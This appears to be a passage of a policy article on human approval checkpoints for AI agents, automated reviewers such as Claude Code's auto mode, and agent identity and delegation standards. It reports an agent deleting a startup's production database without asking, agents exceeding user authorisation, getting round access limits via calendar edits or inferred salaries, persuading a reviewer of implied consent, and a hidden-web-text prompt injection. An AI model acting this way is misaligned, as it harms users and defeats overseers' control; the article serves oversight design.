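Approval triggers for irreversible actions and those defined by the user are easy to program. For example, a payment tool can require approval for every payment, or only for payments above 200 euros. The trigger for high-stakes actions needs somebody to judge the consequences beforehand, and the trigger for atypical actions needs a record of normal behaviour, which a new agent does not have.

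IMDA leaves these judgements to the organisation. It says checkpoints "can include" the four kinds, and it sets no amounts or deadlines. Of the five degrees, the triggers fall under recommended, though IMDA gives better examples than most official advice does.

Both versions also recommend that approval requests be short and readable, without long logs or raw data. A yes or no is enough for opening a database, but a reviewer may do better to edit an agent's plan before approving it. In the revision, IMDA added that the request should make the risk clear, perhaps with a risk or confidence score, and that an organisation can require a written justification from the reviewer before a high-risk decision.

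The advice on auditing grew most. In January, IMDA asked organisations to audit the effectiveness of human oversight regularly but did not explain how. The revision suggests measuring override rates and response times and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Reviewers should have the expertise to judge what they see, and someone who cannot program may lack it when an agent writes software for them. If the approval system fails or no supervisor is reachable, the agent's action should be denied by default.

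However, a low override rate could mean either that reviewers are approving requests without reading them or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. An organisation could find out which by planting a few harmful requests and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Anthropic later ran a large-scale experiment of this kind.

The case studies are the most detailed part of the revision. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. It asks before it changes a file, and that permission lasts for one session. It also asks before it runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but that approval is permanent for the project or the command. The longer approval for shell commands is strange, since they can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly makes up for this by watching for suspicious variants of approved commands. If a developer has approved a command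 that fetches a web page, and the agent later attaches a second instruction to it, CodeBuddy can ask again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, noting for instance that a backup will not alter the original database.

X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has a person make the decision at two points in its process, the shortlist and the final selection. Both companies have specified approval for their own products, but IMDA has not done the same for other companies.

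### European law requires oversight, without approval of each action

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to an extent that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well.

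Nothing in that list requires the system to wait for human approval. An AI recruitment agent could reject 400 applicants overnight and arguably satisfy Article 14, provided that a competent person understood its limits and could overrule or stop it, although other laws may prohibit this. The Act requires something like approval in one case. Where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

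The Article requires human oversight of the uses in Annex III from December 2027, but it does not cover approval of an agent's individual actions.

### The American warning about too much approval

NIST listed approvals as an example of oversight in its January 2026 request for information, but became more cautious about them during the year. In a blog post of 27 August, it grouped heavy use of approvals with sharing passwords and granting overly broad access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, NIST warned in the post that "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" would revive weaknesses that access control specialists have spent decades trying to remove.

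NIST compared approval fatigue to fatigue with multi-factor authentication, the second check, often on a phone, that follows a password. People who see many such prompts start to accept them by reflex, and attackers exploit this by sending them repeatedly. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, NIST also thought that relying too heavily on approval could weaken accountability. This conflicts with the idea that an approval shows who is liable. If a manager taps yes 400 times in a day, a log entry showing that they approved a disastrous transfer is poor evidence that they made a considered decision.

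As an alternative, NIST pointed to a "flight plan", in which a person approves the limits of a task beforehand and the system stops an agent that exceeds them. One of Singapore's case studies describes a similar approach at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, according to IMDA, the human resources director signs a credential specifying which employee records the agent may open and the largest total it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. The director makes one decision a month and has time to think about it. Mistakes inside the limits, such as paying the wrong person the right amount, need some other check.

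On 27 October NIST published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Among other things, the tenets "bring humans in when the stakes rise", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. This is a recommendation, and the phrase doesn't specify how high the stakes must be. NIST may set a threshold later, because it intends the project to end in a detailed practice guide.

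On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners published guidance on adopting agents carefully. According to Apostolu's *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, it advises starting with controlled deployments and limiting access to sensitive resources. Apostolu works for Okta, which sells identity software, so this summary may stress the parts about access.

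### Prompts in company products

Some companies' agents were already asking users for confirmation before IMDA wrote its triggers for human approval. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 and said it would ask the user before submitting an order or sending an email, and would hand the browser back for passwords and payment details. In December 2025, Google described similar confirmations for the agent in its Chrome browser, for actions including purchases and messages. Both companies mostly required confirmation for actions that IMDA would call irreversible.

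Coding agents need approval far more often, because one task can involve hundreds of commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran a command or modified a file. Users who tired of this had two alternatives, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, but they then had to configure each new capability. Or they could turn off all approval prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag.

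Anthropic (2026) argued in its comment to CAISI on 9 March 2026 that if every action needs approval, "much of the efficiency benefit disappears" and the person might as well do the work. It wanted people to set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this position, since customers pay for agents that save them time. The argument still holds when checking an agent's steps takes a person nearly as long as doing them.

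### Recognising a consequential action beforehand

Human approval prevents harm only if the software identifies a consequential action before it happens, and the person reviewing it understands the request and refuses it if it is harmful. Otherwise the action goes ahead, sometimes with a record that a person approved it.

Some actions are easy to recognize as consequential. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent did this with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted both the database and the backups. PocketOS's founder described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published in Crane.

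The deletion happened on 24 April according to Crane, whose post dated 25 April places it on the previous afternoon, though many outlets give 25 April. A news report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday, which supports the earlier date.

According to that report, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials did not match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, without asking first. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the small error became a large one because an access token with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another, Railway's interface deleted a volume without asking for confirmation,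 and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, and PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

Permanent deletion is on IMDA's list, and any programmer could have marked that command as dangerous in advance, but the agent could run it without passing a checkpoint. A confirmation prompt from Railway's interface might not have helped, because the agent was making the call and could have answered yes. The request for approval has to reach a person through a channel the agent cannot use.

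Other consequential actions are much harder to spot. In its comment to CAISI, Anthropic described an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A rule requiring approval before sending messages would miss this. In another of its examples, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent was allowed to read all of these, so no single step obviously calls for an approval prompt. IMDA's trigger for atypical behaviour might catch either agent if somebody defines normal behaviour narrowly enough, but a narrower definition will also make the agent stop more often to ask about harmless actions.

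### Understanding the request

Anthropic gives a third example, in which a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes those that fit either. If the agent first asks "Delete the emails as requested?", the user will say yes. A prompt that showed the number of emails and a few senders would reveal the mistake.

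The same problem could have arisen at PocketOS. If the agent had asked permission to delete a volume in the test environment, a developer might reasonably have agreed. The request would have seemed routine unless the agent had also explained that the token gave access to the live system and that the deletion would also erase the backups. An agent without this information could not have included it.

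Plain-language explanations like CodeBuddy's help people who cannot read a command, but an explanation can repeat the misunderstanding behind the command. Anthropic met a related problem when it built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code. It hides the agent's own messages from the reviewer because, it says, the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. Including those messages and the output of the agent's tools made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. This result does not show whether an agent's explanations mislead human reviewers as much, but human reviewers usually read them.

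People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 per cent of the individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Taste probably explains part of the gap, since a user may reject a safe plan because it is poorly designed. But a plan is also written for a reader and comes up once per task, which gives the user a better chance to object.

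### Refusing a bad request

Anthropic has published two acceptance rates for Claude Code's approval prompts, 93 per cent in the engineering post and 97 per cent in August 2026. Neither rate proves that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also accept 97 per cent of requests if that share were harmless.

The experiment Anthropic reported in August is better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded the answer. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

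The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because their own projects were not at risk in the test environment, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them. The company behind the study also wanted to replace the prompts. Even so, real users' behaviour fits the result. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

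Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, so fatigue does not explain the whole result and asking less often would not be enough. Either the prompts gave too little help in judging a command, or people did not expect a coding tool to propose something destructive. Anthropic's comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

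### The approval load of a busy agent

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and one person working an eight-hour day spends 30 seconds answering each of its requests.

| Share of actions flagged | Requests a day | Average gap between requests | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 29 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
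| 5% | 50 | 9 minutes 36 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1 | One a day | 30 seconds |

If the agent asks for approval of every action, the person falls behind even without taking breaks. If it asks about 5 per cent of its actions, approvals take a modest amount of time in total but interrupt the person every ten minutes. Supervising ten such agents means ten times as many requests, so even a 1 per cent rate produces 100 a day.

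Suppose one of the 1,000 actions is harmful and is among the 5 per cent flagged for approval. The person reviewing them sees 50 requests, 49 of them harmless. Approving every request without reading it would be right 98 per cent of the time, so the reviewer learns from experience that reading is a waste of effort.

The chance of stopping a harmful action is the chance that the agent flags it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then refuses it. Anthropic's figures, which come from coding sessions, give a rough estimate of the refusal rate. An agent that asks about every action flags all the harmful ones, but a tired reviewer refuses only about 5 per cent of them. If the agent flags 1 per cent of its actions, including four in five of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer who refuses 17 per cent of those stops about 14 per cent of all harmful actions, which is better but still poor. If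 clearer requests raised the refusal rate to 60 per cent, the reviewer would stop 48 per cent. Under these assumptions, the quality of the request matters more than the flagging rate.

### Anthropic's automatic reviewer

In March 2026 Anthropic responded by introducing a trial of "auto mode" for Claude Code, which takes most of these approval decisions away from the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments and warned that it might still allow some risky actions.

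Anthropic says its agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because developers can review those edits through version control. This is close to the sorting rule that follows from Shavit and colleagues' ledger. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step then reconsiders whatever the filter stopped. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it must stop and ask the user.

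On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4 per cent. For an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, the second step would cut mistaken blocks from about 85 to about four. But the complete system missed more dangerous actions than the filter alone. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

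In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

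By August, Anthropic had switched to comparing auto mode with how an average user responds to prompts, and auto mode did far better. The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have let through. About 110 got past both. The 89 per cent rate probably overstates how well the classifier would do in ordinary work, because the commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous. In the earlier set of 52, the agent had been trying to help, which makes the danger harder to recognise.

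Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, some of the gap would come from the work and not the mode. The experiment is stronger evidence of what a reviewer can catch.

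Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Large organisations could still choose, and Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default later. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending the change from programmers to people who use agents for other work. OpenAI seems to be moving in a similar direction. Its coding agent, Codex, has an "Auto-review" mode. A separate agent decides whether Codex may continue, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI teaches its coding agent to ask permission first*, an unsigned summary of OpenAI's own account.

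A company in Singapore that uses Claude Code with its default settings now has the automated monitoring that IMDA recommends alongside human approval, but much less human approval. It can add its own checkpoints. Neither IMDA nor Article 14 prescribes an amount, a minimum review time or the contents of a request, so a developer can loosen its approval prompts without breaking any official rule.

Claude Code still has some hard limits. For example, its classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. On those plans, the software no longer stops to ask for approval by default, as it would have a year earlier. Government documents have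 so far recommended human approval but not required it.

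## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

Suppose the Lisbon agent, while comparing hotels, starts a second agent to buy the plane ticket. This sub-agent picks a return flight for 310 euros on the airline's website and pays for it. The traveller has talked only to the first agent and may not know that the sub-agent exists. If the ticket is for the wrong weekend, the traveller, the travel app and the airline will all want to know who bought it and who allowed the purchase.

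Documents on "agent identity" often run four things together:

- The agent identifier is only a label, such as a number that the travel app gives the sub-agent.
- Authentication is the check that an agent really is the one its identifier names. The agent usually passes by proving that it holds a secret cryptographic key.
- Delegation is a recorded grant of limited authority. The traveller lets the first agent spend 900 euros on the trip, and the first agent lets the sub-agent buy one ticket for at most 350 euros.
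- Attribution means tracing the purchase to the sub-agent and to the person or organisation responsible for it.

A system can have some of these without the others. Anyone can copy an identifier that nobody authenticates. An airline can authenticate an agent and still not know whether anybody allowed it to spend money. Attribution may also need records that the airline never sees, such as the travel app's log of which customer started the first agent.

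### What the airline sees

At present, the traveller might give the travel app an airline password and a card number. The first agent passes both to the sub-agent, which logs in as the traveller. In NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe this sharing of credentials as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. With recorded delegation, the sub-agent shows the airline its own signed statement instead of logging in to the traveller's account.

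| What the airline wants to know | Borrowed password and card | Recorded delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person or an agent? | It looks like the traveller | An agent, with its own identifier |
| Who is behind it? | The traveller, by assumption | The traveller, through the first agent |
| What may it buy? | Anything the account and the card allow | One return ticket to Lisbon for up to 350 euros |
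| How long does the permission last? | Until the traveller changes the password or cancels the card | Until midnight, or until somebody revokes it |
| Could it be a thief? | Yes, a thief with the password looks the same | Only if the thief also has the agent's key |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a research proposal, includes a sample of such a statement, which engineers call a token, for an email assistant. The token identifies the model (GPT-4), the company that provides it, the particular running copy, the user who delegated the work and the purpose. It permits the assistant to read email, draft email and view the calendar, but not to send email. It expires after 24 hours.

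That sample records a single step, from a user to an agent. The ticket purchase has two steps, so the airline has more to check. It has to confirm that the traveller made the first grant, that the first agent was allowed to pass part of it on, that the sub-agent's grant is no wider than the first agent's, and that nobody has revoked either grant. Then it checks that the price is within the limit.

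Even with a valid chain, the sub-agent could book the wrong weekend if the grant gave a price but no dates. The records would then show that the traveller allowed a ticket of up to 350 euros and that the travel app's agent chose the days, which is more useful in a dispute than a login under the traveller's name. In the OpenAI white paper's story of the Japanese cheesecake, a grant limited to groceries would have given the airline a reason to refuse the sale.

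### Two proposals for what outsiders should learn

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from three problems. Users may be unable to check whether a system has a safety certificate. Investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident. It may also be unclear whom to call to shut down a malfunctioning agent.

"IDs for AI Systems" (2024) proposed giving each AI "instance", which is roughly one user's chat session, an ID made up of an identifier and attributes. The attributes could be any information that helps the other party, such as test results, past incidents or the deployer's name. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, because users give different instructions or an attacker may have hijacked one of them. If one instance of a travel app's agent sent an airline nonsense bookings, the airline could use the ID to block that instance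 without locking out the app's other customers. Older labels don't allow this. An API token, the key that software uses to call a service, normally identifies a user or device to one service only, and anyone can type a well-known system's name into a request.

Chan and colleagues wrote that to rely on an ID, the airline must know that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent showing it. They thought existing technology, such as encrypted connections and digital signatures, could handle these three requirements. The airline must also trust that the ID's contents are accurate and trust the issuer, a social problem they left aside. Even a secure ID can be out of date. They noted that as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's safety.

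One of their scenarios is structured like the ticket purchase. A user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent starts several sub-agents, some through different companies. Each sub-agent's ID links back to the first agent's, so the police can follow the links to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, and that IDs might only save them time. They add that a user can break the link by copying the first agent's instructions into a new session.

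They recommended only limited experiments in situations where agents can do the most harm, such as making large payments or contacting people. A payment service might slow down agents without an ID, but it should still let them in.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, wanted a seller to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has given it the permissions it needs. In their example, also a holiday booking, a traveller could paste card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but that depends on the model following that instruction and resisting attacks. They preferred booking services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit themselves.

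Their design extends two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing a password, so that a calendar service can read an itinerary held by an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the person is, and is behind many "log in with" buttons. In the extended version, the traveller logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The airline can then check three tokens: one that describes the traveller, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token. The traveller signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can set limits and an expiry time.

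The two papers differ most on whether an agent must be linked to its user. Chan and colleagues treated a user's identity as sensitive information that might belong in an ID only in high-stakes settings, perhaps visible only to a government. South and colleagues considered a link to a human essential, though an email account can be enough to provide it. Alan Chan co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably reflects their different purposes. A website can block a misbehaving agent without knowing the user's name, but a merchant taking a payment needs to know that somebody authorised it.

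South and colleagues acknowledged that, under their design, the user might have to sign in separately for every service the agent visits, and the identity provider could track the agent across services and build a profile of the user. Verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that the holder can show without contacting the issuer, would reveal less, but they lack some of OpenID Connect's tested mechanisms for renewing and revoking tokens. South and colleagues also worked out delegation from user to agent more fully than delegation from agent to sub-agent. For the latter, they proposed that the sub-agent restate its limits in a structured form for the first agent or the user to approve.

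These ideas reached an official document, Singapore's framework, by an unusually clear route. The framework cites *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper that the OpenID Foundation published on 7 October 2025, according to its comment to NIST (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Tobin South was the white paper's lead author, and Dazza Greenwood and Alex Pentland co-wrote both it and the delegation paper. The citation and the shared authors are good evidence that research on delegation influenced Singapore's regulator through a standards body.

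### NIST's project on agent identity

In the United States, this subject is mainly the responsibility of the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project and was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April. The project is separate from CAISI's January request on agent security.

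Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last for one task or longer, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to bind its identity to a person's when a person has to approve something. At this stage, they had only raised questions about identifiers and delegation.

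The NCCoE cited technical standards and NIST's own guidelines, but no research papers. One of its questions concerns delegation in "on behalf of" scenarios. South and colleagues use the same phrase, but identity engineers used it long before either text, so the shared wording is weak evidence that the NCCoE had read the research.

Booth and colleagues concentrated on agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. They listed office work, security analysis and software development as possible use cases. They excluded outside agents from untrusted sources for the time being, but said later rounds could cover public-facing or individual agents. The first round could therefore help an airline manage its own agents, but not deal with the traveller's sub-agent at the checkout.

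The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on NIST's next steps. NIST has since published a summary of the comments on an online hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of during a fixed comment period, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

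Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the comments to make recommendations in their August post. They wanted organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind these to the identity of the user or system that operates it. They criticised permanent API keys because anyone who finds one can use it, so the key doesn't prove who is using it. They also objected to running an agent on a laptop under the user's own account, because the agent can then act as the user with all the user's access, and the organisation finds it hard to keep a central list of its agents.

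Most of the advice is for employers. NIST conceded that when a consumer uses an agent, a business has little or no control over the agent's identity and may struggle to tell it from a human, especially if the consumer has shared a password. NIST thought people would keep sharing passwords until the secure method was also the easy one. A reader commented below the post that an agent can switch tools or hand work to another agent after somebody has authorised it, so the work can drift from what that person originally allowed even when every identity is known and every permission is valid.

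Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo wrote the ten tenets of 27 October with Tom Clancy of the non-profit MITRE. Besides bringing people in when the stakes rise, the tenets ask for the following, in the summary by Biometric Update:

- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- Others can trace the agent back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.

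- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from its own decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, shows what it did.

NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. Its example is the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them. According to Biometric Update, NIST says that stopping such an attack takes delegation, least privilege, separate rules and predictable access decisions together. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the Lisbon agent to buy gift cards. The model may follow the instruction, but the purchase will still fail if the traveller's grant covers only travel bookings and a fixed rule outside the model checks each payment against the grant.

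NIST recommends the tenets but acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not yet fully meet every one of them, and it has made closing the gap a task for the project. The August post already showed several of the gaps. Standards for authenticators that belong to an agent and bind it to a consumer were still at an early stage, and engineers were still working on ways to pass a shrinking set of permissions down a chain of agents. The post also acknowledged that there might be no standard for how often to ask a person, and that specialists had not yet agreed on a preferred way of deploying agents, which affects how to identify them.

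The scope had also grown by October, with tenets that cover both consumer and enterprise uses. NIST plans demonstrations in both settings. Its planned practice guide, in the SP 1800 series, is to include example architectures and instructions for building them. That detail could be enough to count identifiers and delegation as specified.

### Standards, drafts and products

Most of the standards the NCCoE is considering predate AI agents. Besides OAuth and OpenID Connect, they include SPIFFE, a framework that gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems. A company that already uses them can register an agent much as it registers any other program, and delete the registration when the task is over.

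Delegation to a sub-agent is harder, which *AI Identity* (2026) attributes to two assumptions in OAuth, that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one client to one service. An agent may act hours after the person has gone and call several services in a row. Without changes to OAuth, developers either let the agent replay the user's token, and so impersonate the user, or give it a broad permanent key. The analysis found no widely deployed token with an explicit delegation chain that outsiders can verify cryptographically.

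Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, comes close because its tokens can list the earlier actors in a chain. But under its rules, the receiving service bases its decision on the current actor and treats the earlier ones as information only. The airline would see that the first agent was involved but would not check what that agent was allowed to pass on.

Several groups are trying to fill the gap. The table gives the status of their work as NIST described it in August 2026. The entries for AIMS and OIDC-A instead come from *AI Identity* and from the proposal itself.

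| Standard or draft | What it would add for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Limited access; identities for running programs | Available; NIST expects them to evolve for agents |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions, such as one ticket under 350 euros | Available |
| WIMSE | Identities for programs that work across several systems | Emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | New capabilities on top of OAuth and SPIFFE | Emerging |
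| Transaction Tokens | Permissions that narrow as one agent passes work to another | In development |
| AIMS | Management of agent identities | Early draft at the IETF |
| FIDO's work on agents | Agent authenticators bound to a consumer's identity | Early phase |
| OIDC-A | Agent and delegation details in OpenID Connect tokens | Research proposal of 2025 |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardises much of how the internet works. Anybody can submit a draft to it, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. So a company that says its product follows an IETF draft may not have adopted anything the IETF has agreed to.

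The OpenID Foundation similarly says in its white paper that today's frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios, and it lists delegated authority and agents' own identities among the complex long-term questions. The foundation told NIST that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

Industry groups and vendors began work on agent identity before the standards were finished. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* on 20 March 2026, while the NCCoE was still collecting comments. Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025, which gives agents built with its tools an entry in the same company directory that holds employees' accounts. Fisher and Galluzzo found many vendors building registries of agents, with credentials, delegation and policy controls attached. A company that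 installs such a product can go straight to enforcement, since its servers can reject any agent missing from the directory.

Some agents also identify themselves to organizations other than the company that runs them. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests to websites, using a standard for signed web messages that the IETF had published in 2024. An IETF working group also took up the use of such signatures for bots and agents that year. A signature lets an airline confirm that a request comes from OpenAI's agent, but it contains no proof of delegation, so the airline cannot tell from it which user sent the agent or what that user allowed.

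Payment networks provide some of the missing identification. Mastercard announced special payment credentials for agents in April 2025, and in October 2025 Visa announced a protocol that lets merchants tell approved agents from other bots. Both companies could insist on credentials much more easily than an airline could, because they already had contracts with banks and merchants and could decline a payment.

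### Why public identifiers stalled

No government requires AI agents in general to show an identifier to the websites they visit, and no official register lists agents and the people behind them. Public identifiers have only been mentioned as an idea, while identifiers used inside organisations have reached official recommendations and commercial products. Plausible reasons for the slower progress on public identifiers are privacy concerns, the absence of a body to issue them, agents' use of ordinary browser sessions, and a lack of enforcement.

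Privacy is the objection to agent IDs that researchers discuss most. Chan and colleagues warned that websites could track an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, that governments could force deployers to reveal their users, and that companies might rank people by information attached to their agents. If most services came to prefer agents with IDs, people would have little choice but to accept these risks. The objection is weaker inside a company, since employers already log what staff do on their systems.

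Privacy explains only part of the difference. It is a good reason not to put a person's name on every visit to a website, but it poorly explains the lack of an identifier at the checkout. The airline already needs the traveller's name for the ticket, so an identifier for the sub-agent would add little to what it knows. A signature that names only the company operating the agent reveals nothing about the user. Chan and colleagues also described ways to show different information to different parties.

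The lack of an issuer explains more. An employer can issue identities to its own agents and have its own servers accept them, but nobody can do the same for organizations that have no prior relationship. South and colleagues suggested that model developers could act as identity providers. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an Agent Name Service based on domains. It also lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the companies that want agents to have their own identities. A business facing several competing schemes, such as an airline, has good reason to wait before adopting one.

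The problem is worse for an agent on the traveller's own laptop, because the traveller would have to obtain an identifier without help. Chan and colleagues pointed to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated the certificates websites use to prove their identity, as a possible model. A similar service for agents would remove the cost of obtaining an identifier but would not give the traveller a reason to want one.

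An agent that opens the airline's site in the traveller's own browser, already logged in, looks to the airline like the traveller. NIST has remarked that businesses may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a person. If they can't, they also can't tell which visitors are agents that failed to show an identifier. An airline could require identifiers from agents that declare themselves, but those agents would then face an extra check that undeclared agents avoid. Within a company, administrators can block such agents by controlling which programs run on which machines.

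Enforcement depends on the same ability to tell agents from people, and on businesses being willing to lose customers. An airline that turns away agents without identifiers may send their owners to a competitor. The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, suggests how this can change. Chan and colleagues attribute its adoption to awareness of its benefits and to joint pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations, without central enforcement. Browsers warned users about sites without HTTPS, so site owners who did nothing lost visitors. There is no equivalent pressure for agents yet. Firms that already stand between many agents and many sellers, such as payment networks and companies that filter web traffic, are best placed to apply it.

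The payment networks are the most useful comparison. They already had an issuer and the power to refuse payments before they announced anything for agents, and they moved within months of one another. This suggests that issuing and enforcing IDs are the main obstacles, though the comparison doesn't settle the privacy question, because a card payment identifies the payer anyway. NIST's reason for starting inside enterprises, which was control and visibility, points to the same obstacles.

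Some people still argue for public identification. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software, told NIST that every agent doing work should have a unique identifier tied to its owning organisation, its authorised capabilities and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. This goes further than South and colleagues, who would accept an email account as the link to a user. It would make attribution much stronger but create the privacy risks that Chan and colleagues described, and it does not settle who would check the legal person's identity.

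*AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of a public registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. The registry, which is very small, gives each system a permanent number and a public profile page. The record contains the system's name and type, the underlying model and its version, the human operator, and links to the papers, datasets or software it has worked on. A journal could ask for the number when it receives a manuscript, look it up and store it with the article.

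Scientific publishing is a good place to try agent identifiers. A journal can refuse a manuscript without one, authors have a reason to register because they want credit for their work, and papers already name the people behind them. Authentication is harder. Chan and colleagues observed that ORCID, the numbering system for human researchers, cannot reliably verify that someone who quotes a number owns it. A registry of agents that only lists numbers would have the same weakness, and an airline has more to lose from a false identifier than a journal does.

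## Activity records and who may see them

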